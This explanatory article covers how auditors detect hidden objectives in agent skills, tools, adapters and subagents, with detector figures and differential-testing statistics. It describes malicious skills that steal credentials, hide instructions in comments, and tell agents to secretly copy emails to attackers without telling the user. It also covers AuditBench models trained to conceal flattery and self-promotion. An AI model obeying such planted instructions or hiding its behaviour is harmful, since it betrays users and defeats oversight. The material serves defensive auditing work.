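# Detecting hidden objectives in AI components through their effect on a host model

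## What are a component, a host model and a hidden objective?

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it read files, run commands and use services on the internet. Most people who build an agent start with a model and an agent program from one company and add parts that other people wrote, much as programmers add code libraries. Each added part is a component. The host model, or host, is the model that receives the component, together with its agent software.

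A component can do its advertised job and also serve a purpose that its maker never mentioned. This hidden objective often shows only in how the host model behaves once the component is in place, so auditors, such as a company's security staff or a marketplace operator, have to study the two together. How they do this depends first on the type of component.

### Four kinds of component

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it. Anthropic introduced the format, which is now an open standard. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for filling out PDF forms, which contains general instructions, a separate file about forms, and a Python script that extracts the form fields. According to Agent Skills, the standard's official site, agents load skills in stages. At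 startup the agent reads only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, it reads the full instructions and follows them, opening further files or running scripts as needed. A skill therefore reaches the host mainly as text in its context, which is the text a model has before it when it produces its next words. Scripts are a partial exception, because when the agent runs a script, its output enters the context but its source code does not (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026).

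A tool is a program or remote service that the host calls and whose answer it reads. Many tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The specification page *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) uses a weather service as its example. The host sees the tool's name, a one-line description and the inputs it expects. It sends "New York" and gets back a report of 72°F and partly cloudy skies. A tool like this affects the host mainly through the data it returns, but its description is also in the host's context before any call.

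An adapter works quite differently, because the host never reads it. It is a small file of changes to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. A clinic might use one to make a general model write discharge letters in the house format. Most adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

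W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A might have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The adapter then stores about 131,000 numbers for that matrix, compared with 16.8 million in W. Implementations usually also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor. Loading the file in effect makes the host a slightly different model on every input, not only on discharge letters.

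The last kind of component, a subagent, is a model that carries out part of a task for another model, the orchestrator. Anthropic's documentation page *Subagents in the SDK* shows a code reviewer that has its own instructions and can only read and search files. The reviewer works in a separate conversation, and the orchestrator receives only its final message. So a subagent influences its host, the orchestrator, through messages, and the host may act on a conclusion without seeing the work behind it.

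These boundaries are not always clear. For instance, a remote "tool" may use a language model, and the host's side of the exchange would look the same either way.

### What counts as a hidden objective

A hidden objective is a goal that a component serves but its stated purpose does not disclose. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for testing skills, gives the example of a document formatter. The formatter should read the document the user gave it. If it also searches the computer for access tokens and sends them elsewhere, it is serving somebody else's purpose. This judgement depends as much on the advertised task as on the action, because a program whose stated job is to contact an online service has good reason to read the token for that service.

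Harm alone does not show that a component has a hidden objective, because many components are simply bad. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, confirmed 307 failures that skills had caused. In 125 of them, the agent failed a task that it passed without the skill or with a different one. In the other 182, it succeeded but used much more time and computation. In 86 of the 125 failed tasks, the agent had followed plausible guidance and left out something the task required or implemented it wrongly. Such defects benefit nobody in particular, whereas a hidden objective pushes outcomes in a consistent direction, so a single bad run will often not be enough to tell the two apart.

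A component that favours its publisher has a hidden objective only if its description doesn't disclose the bias. Suppose a hotel chain publishes a booking tool and its description states that the chain's own hotels come first. The tool is biased, but the user can allow for that or choose another. If the description instead promises the best available price and the ranking still favours the chain, the tool has a hidden objective, even though the host's recommendations might be identical in both cases.

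In practice, the hardest case to distinguish from a hidden objective is probably an instruction that an outsider has planted in a web page. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained on its project blog that language models follow instructions they find in content, and cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from those an attacker has put in a web page, an email or a calendar event. A search tool with no hidden objective can therefore return a hostile page whose instructions the host may follow. The goal is then the page author's, not the toolmaker's. But if a skill directs the host to fetch further instructions from an address that the skill's maker runs, the page is part of the component because the maker controls it, even though an inspector may not look there.

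A skill's hidden objective is the goal its maker built it to serve. A text file or a short program that copies tokens to a server has no goals of its own. "Maker" here includes anyone who controlled the contents of the version under test, because a thief who takes over an author's account gains the author's full control of the skill.

A subagent or an adapted model can pursue a goal in a more literal sense. Here, that only means that it can choose different actions in different circumstances and still steer towards one result. The closest experimental case is *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or self-promotion, and then trained not to admit to them. After the second step, the models rarely admitted to these behaviours. A model might also acquire a goal in training that its maker neither intended nor noticed. That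 goal would also meet the definition because the stated purpose would not disclose it, even though nobody set out to deceive.

A skill can also pass a goal on to the host. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which presents a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, describes published skills that rewrote the host agent's statement of its purpose. The skill's text still has no goal of its own, but the model that reads the text may start to act as if it had one.

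### Why the auditor looks at the host

Most components can do little on their own. A skill's instructions have no effect until an agent follows them, and the agent then acts with whatever access its user has given it, which can include private files and stored passwords. Users tend to grant more than they realise. According to Li and colleagues' analysis of the skill format, the user sees a description that implies a few actions, but the approval covers everything the agent can do. It also lasts into later sessions, even if the author changes the skill in the meantime. Authors can list the tools that a skill needs, but the standard does not require agent software to enforce the list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies it, but Anthropic's kit for building agents does not read it.

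Each part of a component can also look innocent on its own. Some of the skills that Guo and colleagues built divide an attack between text and code. The text tells the agent to prepare a file, and a script later uses that file to complete the harmful action. Neither half has to look fully malicious, and the harm arises only when the host carries out both. They built 568 working examples of this type and confirmed each one by running it in an isolated environment. They argue that detection is hard because malice in a skill usually lies in how the actions it calls for relate to the task it advertises, rather than in a suspicious line that a scanner could match.

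A component's surroundings also matter. Model Context Protocol notes that an email search tool is neither safe nor dangerous by itself, because the risk depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session. The same skill may also run in an isolated environment on one platform and with the user's full privileges on another.

For these reasons, auditors prefer to observe the host, typically by running it with and without the component. The host's behaviour is still only evidence of the component's objective. A cautious host may refuse a malicious instruction from the component, which prevents harm on that host but leaves the hidden objective unchanged. A clean result with one host is therefore weak evidence that the component will be harmless with another.

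### What an auditor can see

In black-box testing, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box testing also lets the auditor see the code, the weights or the activations (the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input). An auditor with access between these two levels can still have much useful material, especially the trace, which is the ordered record of what an agent read, wrote, ran and said during a task.

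Papers use different names for this middle ground. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and records of tool calls but not the model's weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same word for a limited view of the model's internals, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts source code and logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box". Naming the material itself is safer, especially since some components lack some of it.

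| Component | Source text or code | Trace | Weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Instructions and scripts, in full | The host's trace | None of its own |
| Tool on the user's machine | Program code, if the maker supplies it | Calls, results and effects on the machine | Usually none |
| Remote tool | Name, description and expected inputs | Calls and results only | None within reach |
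| Adapter | None; perhaps the training data | The adapted host's trace | The weight changes, and activations when loaded |
| Subagent run locally | Its instructions and list of tools | Its inner messages as well as its report | Only if its model's weights are available |
| Remote subagent | A public description | Task status, messages and results | None within reach |

An auditor who has an adapter's file has the whole adapter, but cannot read it the way one reads instructions. A skill is fully legible but has no internals to measure. The auditor can examine activations in the host model that reads the skill, but only if the host's weights are available, which they are not for many commercial models.

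Traces also differ in depth. An agent's own log may miss what a script did, because the agent sees only the script's output. Guo and colleagues therefore recorded the requests that every process made to the operating system, which exposed file access and network connections whether or not the agent mentioned them.

Remote components typically give an auditor the least to inspect. The Model Context Protocol specification requires agent software to treat a tool's labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An operator can, for example, label a tool read-only and still have it delete files. The server's list of tools may also change, so an audit covers the service only as it was on the day of the audit. Remote subagents are similar. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide to a protocol for delegating work between agents, explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque,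 so the caller does not get access to its tools, memory, model or plan.

### Triggers, backdoors and counting errors

Hidden behaviour may appear only under a certain condition, called a trigger, such as a phrase in the user's request, a date, or the presence of a password file. In AI models, a backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone planted to appear only when its trigger is present. In computer security, the word also means a secret way into a machine. Triggers are a particular problem for black-box testing because a tester who never meets the condition sees nothing unusual, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes black-box methods as unreliable for finding backdoors. However, more access does not automatically produce better audits. In *AuditBench*, where some of the hidden behaviours showed up in ordinary conversation, the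 best black-box tools did better than the white-box ones.

Any method of detection makes two kinds of error: it misses harmful components and it flags harmless ones. Four measures summarise them.

- Recall is the share of harmful components that the method flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless components that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged components that really are harmful.
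- F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

The counts below come from tests by Guo and colleagues on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. Sentry Skill Scanner combines fixed rules with a language model's judgement. VirusTotal passes files through many antivirus engines. Attention Tracker is a research method for spotting planted instructions.

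| | Sentry Skill Scanner | VirusTotal | Attention Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 3,880 | 851 | 3,944 |
| Harmful, missed | 64 | 3,093 | 0 |
| Harmless, flagged | 937 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Harmless, passed | 3,063 | 3,996 | 0 |
| Recall | 98.4% | 21.6% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 23.4% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Precision | 80.5% | 99.5% | 49.6% |
| F1 | 88.6% | 35.5% | 66.4% |

Attention Tracker flagged every skill, which makes it useless as a detector, yet its F1 is nearly twice VirusTotal's. A high F1 therefore means little without the false-positive rate. The false-positive counts are also somewhat uncertain, because the skills counted as benign were the most downloaded ones on a marketplace that had already screened them, and a few could still be harmful.

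Precision also depends on how common harmful components are. Half of this test set was malicious. On ClawHub, a large public marketplace, the security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or about one in 50. If Sentry Skill Scanner kept the same recall and false-positive rate on 10,000 skills with one in 50 malicious, it would catch about 197 of the 200 malicious skills but also flag about 2,300 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 80% to about 8%.

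## Why is reading a component before installing it not enough?

You can check a skill by reading it, since its instructions and scripts are plain text. A program can also search thousands of skills without running any of them. This is called static analysis, and the programs that do it for skills are usually called scanners. They are worth using, but the text often doesn't show whether a sensitive operation serves the user or whether a suspicious piece of code would ever run.

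### What scanners do well

Scanners are fast and cheap. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that scores a skill from its main instruction file, SKILL.md. On part of one graphics processor, the model scored 1,000 skills in about four and a half minutes, so it could score a registry of 100,000 in under eight hours. It caught 95.6% of malicious skills from attack families absent from its training data, but it raised many more false alarms on harmless skills from unfamiliar sources. General chat models cost $0.80 to $8.80 per 1,000 skills for the same job.

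Some scanners also read the whole package. VirusTotal (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash model to read SKILL.md and any scripts or other files it refers to. The model summarises what the skill actually does, for example whether it downloads and runs outside code or reads sensitive data, and ignores what the skill claims to do. An analyst can then decide in a minute or two whether a skill deserves a closer look.

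Attackers also repeat themselves, which makes crude malware easier to catch. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public sites, and 81% of them came from two accounts. VirusTotal ranked at the top of the detectors they tested when they counted only these real-world skills, but near the bottom when they used their full collection. Its recall varied by as much as 66 percentage points depending on the test set. Scanners therefore probably do better against the malware now in circulation than they would against malware from a careful author.

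The security company Trail of Bits reports in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) that, in its own tests, reworked malicious skills got past many marketplace scanners. Approval also covers only the package that the scanner received, and what the package links to can change later, as Constantin reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (2026).

### Sensitive operations are often legitimate

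A program that steals keys reads a key and sends it over the network, but so does any legitimate program that uses an online service. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied the public registry of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and found evidence of privileged operations in 85% of the skills they could read, so a scanner that flagged every such operation would flag most of the registry.

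Suppose a skill's advertised job is to send email, and its script contains one of these two lines:

```
post("api.mailservice.example/send", key=MAIL_KEY, body=message)
post("api.mailmetrics.example/send", key=MAIL_KEY, body=message)
```

Suppose one line of code sends a key and a message to the email company that issued the key, and another line sends both to a different address. A rule that flags code for reading a key and then sending data would match both lines. A person might notice the different address, but would still have to find out who runs it. It could belong to a thief or to a contractor that the email company uses, and the file doesn't show which.

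Thieves can disguise malicious instructions as ordinary ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, describe a workflow skill that collected keys and passwords and sent them to an address labelled as an "analytics" service. Another skill was a near-exact copy of a legitimate one for making presentations, with three extra lines that told the agent to run a "backup" script. The script uploaded the user's files to somebody else's server. Making a backup is a reasonable thing for a skill to do, so a hurried reader would probably have accepted the extra lines.

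Scanners often disagree about the same skill. Xiong and Zhang compared the results of three scanners on 61,990 skills and found disagreement on 23,702 (38%). A flag also doesn't confirm an attack. Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) found a critical security issue in 13.4% of skills, compared with about one confirmed malicious payload for every 50 skills on ClawHub.

Human reviewers also may not see all the text. In October 2026 VirusTotal published *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*, an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills. One familiar way to hide an instruction is to put it in a comment that disappears when a web page displays the file but still reaches the model. Liu and colleagues counted 16 instructions hidden in comments, invisible characters or similar places among the malicious skills they confirmed. A scanner that reads the raw file has an advantage over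 a person here because the raw file includes the hidden text.

### Comparing what a skill claims with what it contains

If the same operation can be harmless in one skill and malicious in another, a sensible next step is to compare each operation with the skill's stated purpose. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a system called Behavioral Integrity Verification that does this. The study comes from a vendor, and the team's summary of it, *Trust No Skill*, also advertises the company's products. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026), a paper by three of the company's researchers, describes the full method.

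The system uses a fixed list of 29 capabilities, such as reading a file, sending data over the network or overriding the agent's other instructions. It extracts two sets of capabilities from each skill. The first, D, contains what the skill's metadata declare, which includes its description and any list of permissions. The second, A, contains what the code and instructions actually do. Ordinary programs analyse the code and the structured fields, while a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the prose and has to support its findings with quotations. The system then compares the sets:

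Undeclared capabilities = A \ D

Unused declarations = D \ A

The backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". If a translation skill declares only network access but its script also reads stored passwords, "reads passwords" is an undeclared capability. The system also follows data through the code, most thoroughly in Python, so it can connect code that reads a file with code elsewhere that sends data over the network.

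Wu and colleagues applied the system to 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry in early 2026. It found 250,706 mismatches. By their main count, 80% of skills had at least one, and by a broader count 91% did. Because most skills have a mismatch, finding one is very weak evidence that a skill has a hidden objective.

They therefore used a set of rules and the language model to sort 163,754 of the mismatches by likely cause. They attributed 81.1% to oversight, such as a documentation error or a permission that the author had copied from a template and never used. This share includes about 8,000 cases that the classifier could not place. The other 18.9% looked adversarial, and the proportion varied greatly with the type of capability:

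| Type of mismatch | Share labelled adversarial |
|---|---|
| Instructions that try to control the agent | 96% |
| Credentials | 56% |
| Network | 37% |
| Running other programs | 12% |
| Files | 10% |

At the level of whole skills, 2,490 (5.0%) appeared to contain a multi-step attack, most often one that reads a secret and then transmits it. (Two patterns account for 70.5% of these skills in the paper. Unit 42's summary gives 88%.)

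The labels for intent are uncertain because the researchers did not run the skills, and the human review of 150 mismatches did not check those labels. The 18.9% is therefore an estimate, made by rules and a language model, of why somebody left something out. The labels are a reasonable way to decide which skills to examine first, but they do not establish how many authors were hostile.

Wu and colleagues also tested the system as a detector on 404 malicious and 502 harmless skills, and it caught 93% of the malicious ones. However, the researchers had generated 360 of the 404 themselves, using methods from earlier papers. The system caught 28 of the 44 real malicious skills, while the same language model caught only 14 when it read the skills without the structured comparison. The comparison seems to help a good deal, but the sample is small and the system still missed more than a third of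 the real malicious skills.

The system can miss a theft because it records that a secret goes to the network but not which address receives it, so it cannot distinguish the two lines in the email example. An author can also truthfully declare network access and then use it for both the advertised job and the theft. Because the system never runs the skill, it can also miss code that a script assembles only while running.

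### Suspicious code may never run

A scanner that finds a suspicious line shows only that the line exists. The line might be an example in the documentation or part of a test that no user will run. Liu and colleagues found that Cisco's Skill Scanner flagged made-up keys in test files and sample commands in instructions.

A study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 used reading only to choose which skills to run. In January 2026, the researchers collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and then narrowed them down.

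| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Collected from the two registries | 98,380 |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 |
| Showed a suspicious sign when run | 762 |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 |

In the first stage, a program searched every skill for 14 patterns, such as code that reads passwords or downloads and runs a script. A language model, GPT-5.2, also looked for manipulative instructions. The researchers then ran all 4,287 flagged skills in isolated environments with a 60-second limit. They started each skill through its documented entry points, gave it varied requests and repeated the run three to five times. Each environment contained fake keys as decoy resources, which are items planted to see whether a component uses them. Monitoring software recorded network traffic, file access and programs' requests to the operating system.

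A skill went to the reviewers if, for example, it sent a decoy key to an outside address or contacted a site its documentation did not mention. Two researchers independently compared the records and the code with the skill's description, and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both judged malice at least probable. They confirmed 157 of the 762 skills. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with good reason to behave suspiciously, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. The reviewers therefore had to compare even observed behaviour with the advertised task. The registries later removed all 157 confirmed skills.

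The researchers labelled 632 vulnerabilities in these skills, an average of about four each. Here, a vulnerability means a single instance of a harmful technique, rather than an accidental weakness as it usually does. The most common technique was downloading and running outside code (159 instances), followed by manipulating the agent's behaviour (119) and collecting credentials (112). SKILL.md files contained 532 of the 632, so a scanner that looked only at separate script files would have missed most of them. Only 209 of the 632 were classed as attacks through instructions, so at least 323 of those in SKILL.md files were of other kinds, such as commands to run outside code.

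Liu and colleagues describe two main types of attack. "Data Thieves" (110 skills) download and run outside code, usually to collect credentials and often to send data away. "Agent Hijackers" (16 skills) override the agent's instructions. One hijacker, an email skill, told the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of messages and not to mention it to the user. Eight skills did both, and the remaining 23 did neither.

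The division may reflect one publisher's methods almost as much as those of attackers in general, because that publisher made 85 of the 157 skills. It used a single template to imitate well-known brands and promised to keep the user's credentials private. Nearly all of the 85 skills downloaded and ran outside code, and at least 75 of them must be among the 110 Data Thieves.

### Why 157 is not an estimate of prevalence

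Liu and colleagues confirmed that 157 of 98,380 skills were malicious, which is 0.16%, or about one in 630. The true share is likely to be higher. Their search did not include running the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, so an attack with an unfamiliar form would not have been counted. A skill could also escape detection by waiting longer than 60 seconds, by acting only on a company's real systems or by recognising the test environment. Wu and colleagues' classifier labelled 8.8% of its registry malicious, about 55 times Liu and colleagues' figure, but the registries were different and a classifier's label requires much less proof than a stolen decoy key.

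To estimate how many malicious skills they had missed, Liu and colleagues examined 413 of the 4,130 skills that had matched a pattern but had not been confirmed as malicious. They judged that 93.2% contained malicious code that the test had not triggered, 4.9% were legitimate security tools, and 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session to work. If 93.2% of all 4,130 contained such code, there would be roughly 3,850 more malicious skills, and the malicious share would rise from 0.16% to about 4%.

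The 93.2% figure seems too high. One of the patterns matches any code that reads a setting with a name like "key" or "token", which ordinary programs do all the time. The paper also describes most of the 605 rejected skills as benign, even though they had behaved suspiciously when run. The figure is based on reviewers reading code that they had not seen do any harm, so it has the same weakness as any other static judgement. Settling this would require running these skills for longer and under more varied conditions.

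## How does comparing a host with and without a component work?

Auditors run the same tasks on the same host with and without the component, then study the differences to find out whether the component caused what the host did. Running the host only with the component doesn't show this. For example, an assistant that recommends a certain laptop might have recommended it anyway.

### The idea comes from software testing

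Software engineers have long used this approach, which they call differential testing. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes its use on C compilers, which translate C code into machine instructions. McKeeman's team generated test programs automatically, gave each one to several compilers and looked for cases in which one compiler produced a different result, crashed or never finished. One compiler, for example, crashed on the number 1E1000.

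A tester normally has to know the correct output for every input, but comparing a host with and without a component lets the tester start from the differences between the two versions' outputs instead. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call the difficulty of distinguishing correct from incorrect output the test oracle problem. Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, discuss the comparison technique at Google, where engineers run two versions of a program on the same input. The technique suits auditors of AI components because they can measure whether a tool changes which laptop an assistant recommends, even though nobody can say which one it ought to recommend.

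McKeeman's cautions also apply to AI components. Two compilers can disagree and both be right, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so a disagreement is only a reason to investigate. The tests also have to reach the part of the program that matters. A compiler rejects random characters at its earliest stage, so his team used seven levels of test, from random characters up to realistic programs. Similarly, testing a skill requires tasks that lead the host to open it.

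Two runs of an AI agent usually differ somewhere even if nothing about the setup has changed, so an auditor has to compare many runs with the component to many runs without it. In compiler testing, by contrast, each difference deserves a look because good compilers rarely produce different results for the same program.

### What the comparison measures

For a given host and task, some traces are likely and others are rare. The quantity the auditor wants is the difference between two probability distributions:

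P(trace | task, host, component) and P(trace | task, host, no component)

A trace can be thousands of words long, so auditors usually reduce it to specific behaviours, such as whether the host recommended a brand or opened a password file. For one behaviour, the effect of the component is:

Effect = average over tasks of (rate with the component − rate without it)

This average should include the runs in which the host ignored the component, because a skill's name and description can change what a host does even if the host never opens the skill. Zhang (2026) makes this point in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate skills and tools.

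Leaving out the runs in which the host didn't use the component can also create an apparent effect where there is none. In Zhang's example, the component does nothing and every run has a 50% chance of success. Suppose the host happens to use the component in exactly the runs that succeed. If an auditor keeps only those runs, the success rate is 100%, compared with 50% in separate runs without the component, so the component appears to raise the success rate by 50 percentage points. Running the same tasks with and without the component doesn't solve this, because the selection happens within each task.

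### What "without" should mean

Each version of the setup is called an arm. The arm with the component is easy to define, but the arm without it has at least four reasonable definitions.

| The "without" arm | What both arms share | What a difference can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Component absent | Task and host | Anything about adding the component, including longer instructions and new abilities |
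| Neutral stand-in | Also the length and format of the added material | The content of the component |
| Rival component | Also the advertised function | What this maker's version does differently from the rival |
| Component present, with an instruction not to use it | Also the component's name and description | Use of the component, mixed with any effect of the instruction |

Comparing the host with and without the component shows the overall effect of installing it, which is useful to someone deciding whether to do so. But removing the component changes several things at once. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that deleting a skill also shortens the text the model reads, so a difference could come from the length rather than the skill's guidance.

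Comparing the component with a neutral stand-in deals with that problem. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, compared data-analysis skills with a skill about setting up office supplies. The stand-in had the same layout as the real skill and was within 1% of its length. The models passed 66.9% of tasks with the office-supply skill, 67.5% with the real ones and 68.3% with none, differences that could be due to chance. Huang calls the stand-in a control but not a harmless placebo, because irrelevant instructions can still change what a model does. *SkillCenter* (2026) used three fixed, irrelevant skills of matching length as a similar control. For an adapter, the natural equivalent would be another adapter of the same size, trained on harmless data.

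A rival component that does the same job is probably the most useful control for finding a hidden objective, because the effects of the advertised job largely cancel out. Two flight-search tools will both make the host talk about flights, so a consistent preference for one airline is easy to notice if it appears with only one of them. The comparison won't reveal a bias that both tools share, such as when both earn commission from that airline, so it helps to use several rivals from unrelated makers.

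Telling the host not to use a component leaves the component's name and description visible to it. But the host may still use the component, and the instruction may itself draw attention to it. Showing the host the description while the agent software blocks the rest of the component gives a cleaner comparison. Neither approach works for an adapter, because the host can't choose to ignore it.

### The noise floor

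Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks, with no change to the setup. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at a temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model choose the same words every time, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks. Small differences in how a server rounds numbers or groups requests can change an early word, and everything the agent does afterwards builds on that word. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

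The noise floor is the difference between runs with identical setups. An auditor measures it by comparing runs of the host without the component to each other. A component's effect is credible only if it clearly exceeds this floor.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) shows how misleading a comparison can be without a same-model control. The study stopped coding agents partway through a task, rebuilt the state of the machine, and continued each run both with a different model and with the same one. It scored how far the later commands differed from the original run, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). In one set of early interruptions, the average score was 0.94 with a different model and 0.67 with the same one, so changing the model accounted for only 0.27 of the 0.94. On another serving setup, the same-model score was 0.23. Because this noise floor varies between setups, an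 auditor has to measure it on the system under test.

Auditors could use the same branching method for a component. They would stop a run just before the host first opens the component, then continue it several times with the component and several times without. This removes differences that arise earlier in the run. Restoring the run to that point may itself disturb it, so that step needs a control too. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which studies why agents fail, replaces one of an agent's actions and compares the outcome with runs restored to the same point that repeat the original action.

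Comparing identical setups can also check the statistical test. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compared 52 pairs of runs of the same undefended agent. A test with a 5% error rate should flag two or three pairs by chance, and the paper's test flagged three. This is only a rough check because the pairs shared some runs.

### A worked example: the shopping tool

Suppose a shopping tool secretly favours one brand of headphones. An auditor gives the host 200 shopping requests with the tool and another 200 with a neutral tool, which returns the same products in random order. The host recommends the brand in 30 runs with the neutral tool (15%) and 54 runs with the audited one (27%), a difference of 12 percentage points.

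To judge whether chance could explain this, the auditor works out how much the difference would vary if the two tools had the same effect. The combined rate is 84 out of 400, or 0.21, so:

Standard error = √(0.21 × 0.79 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0407

z = 0.12 ÷ 0.0407 ≈ 2.95

The standard error is the typical size of a chance difference, and z is the observed difference divided by the standard error. Here z is almost 3, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. If the tools had the same effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would appear in about three of every 1,000 experiments. The result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

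But if the auditor had no particular brand in mind and checked 100 behaviours, such as how often the host recommended each of 100 brands, even a harmless tool would produce about five p-values below 0.05. If the checks were independent, there would be a 27% chance of at least one p-value as low as this one. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of checks. The new threshold is 0.05 ÷ 100 = 0.0005, so the p-value of 0.003 is too high to be significant.

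The result is still a good lead. The auditor should write down the brand and the expected direction, then collect new runs and test only that prediction. Because this is a single test, the threshold is 0.05 again. The original 400 runs can't count towards it, because the prediction came from them.

The new sample should probably be larger. When an auditor picks the most striking of 100 results, luck has usually exaggerated it. Jarmak similarly warns that statistically significant results from small experiments tend to exaggerate the effect. If the true increase is 8 points rather than 12, another 200 runs per arm would detect it only about half the time. The auditor would need about 375 per arm for an 80% chance of detecting it, which is called 80% power.

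Small effects on uncommon behaviours need far more runs. For two rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of runs per arm at 5% significance and 80% power is:

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The auditor needs about 2,300 runs per arm to detect an increase in a behaviour's rate from 1% to 2%. A behaviour with a rare trigger is even harder to detect.

An audit that finds no difference may have had too few runs to detect one. An auditor can check this by planting an effect of known size and seeing whether the test detects it. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* did this for defences against attacks. In one setting, its strict test detected a planted 10-point effect in every trial but a 5-point effect in only 3.6% of them. An auditor who used that test and found nothing could rule out a large effect in that setting but not a moderate one.

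Even if the new sample confirms the result, it shows only that the tool increases recommendations of the brand. The cause might be innocent, such as the tool providing more complete information about that brand's products.

### Repeating and pairing the runs

A single run per task can produce a convincing result that disappears when the tasks are run again. In a comparison Jarmak describes, one agent setup led another by 0.054 points on a scale from 0 to 1 across five tasks. Most of the lead came from one task, where the gap was 0.300. After three runs of each setup, the average lead fell to 0.0035 and the gap on that task was zero.

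Both arms should also use the same tasks. Some shopping requests, such as one for cheap running headphones, will lead to the favoured brand more often whichever tool the host has. If x and y are the scores in the two arms and n is the number of tasks, the variance of the average difference is:

(Var(x) + Var(y) − 2 Cov(x, y)) ÷ n

The covariance is positive when the same tasks score high in both arms. Subtracting it makes the comparison more precise at no extra cost.

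When results are yes or no, McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which the arms disagree. Suppose the auditor had run the same 200 requests with each tool, and the host had recommended the brand with both tools on 20 of them, with only the neutral tool on 10, and with only the audited tool on 34. The totals would still be 30 for the neutral tool and 54 for the audited tool. If the tools had the same effect, the 44 disagreements should split about evenly, and a split of 34 to 10 has a p-value of about 0.0004. With this much agreement between the arms, the same totals would have narrowly passed the Bonferroni threshold.

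Chance alone could have changed the recommendation in some of those 34 requests, so they can't be treated as a list of cases the tool affected. Zhang shows that if a host succeeds half the time in both arms, independent runs will go from success to failure on a quarter of tasks even though the component does nothing. With three runs per arm, the arm with the component would still score lower by chance on about 34% of tasks. To identify the affected requests, the auditor would have to run each one many times.

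Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, provide a good model for the statistics. They tested whether an agent completed more business tasks when it had skills written from records of earlier runs. Their measure was success, but the method works for any behaviour that a run either shows or doesn't. They compared six versions of the skills with no skill, and ran every task five times with each version. Then, for each task, they calculated:

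d = (share of successful runs with the skill) − (share without it)

The effect is the average of d over all tasks, so every task counts equally. To estimate the uncertainty, they used a bootstrap. They repeatedly drew tasks at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average to see how much it varied. They kept all the runs of a task together, because five attempts at one task resemble each other and contain less information than attempts at five different tasks. The shopping auditor would need to do the same with, say, 40 requests run five times each, because the simple formula for z would treat those as 200 independent runs and overstate the evidence.

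Some of the comparisons used a sign-flip test for significance. If a skill has no effect and chance differences are symmetric around zero, each task's difference d is as likely to be positive as negative. The test calculates how often randomly flipping the signs of these differences would produce an average at least as far from zero as the observed one.

They then corrected for the six comparisons with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next smallest by five and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni's but misses fewer real effects. It wouldn't have made the shopping result significant, because it multiplies the smallest of 100 p-values by 100, as Bonferroni's does.

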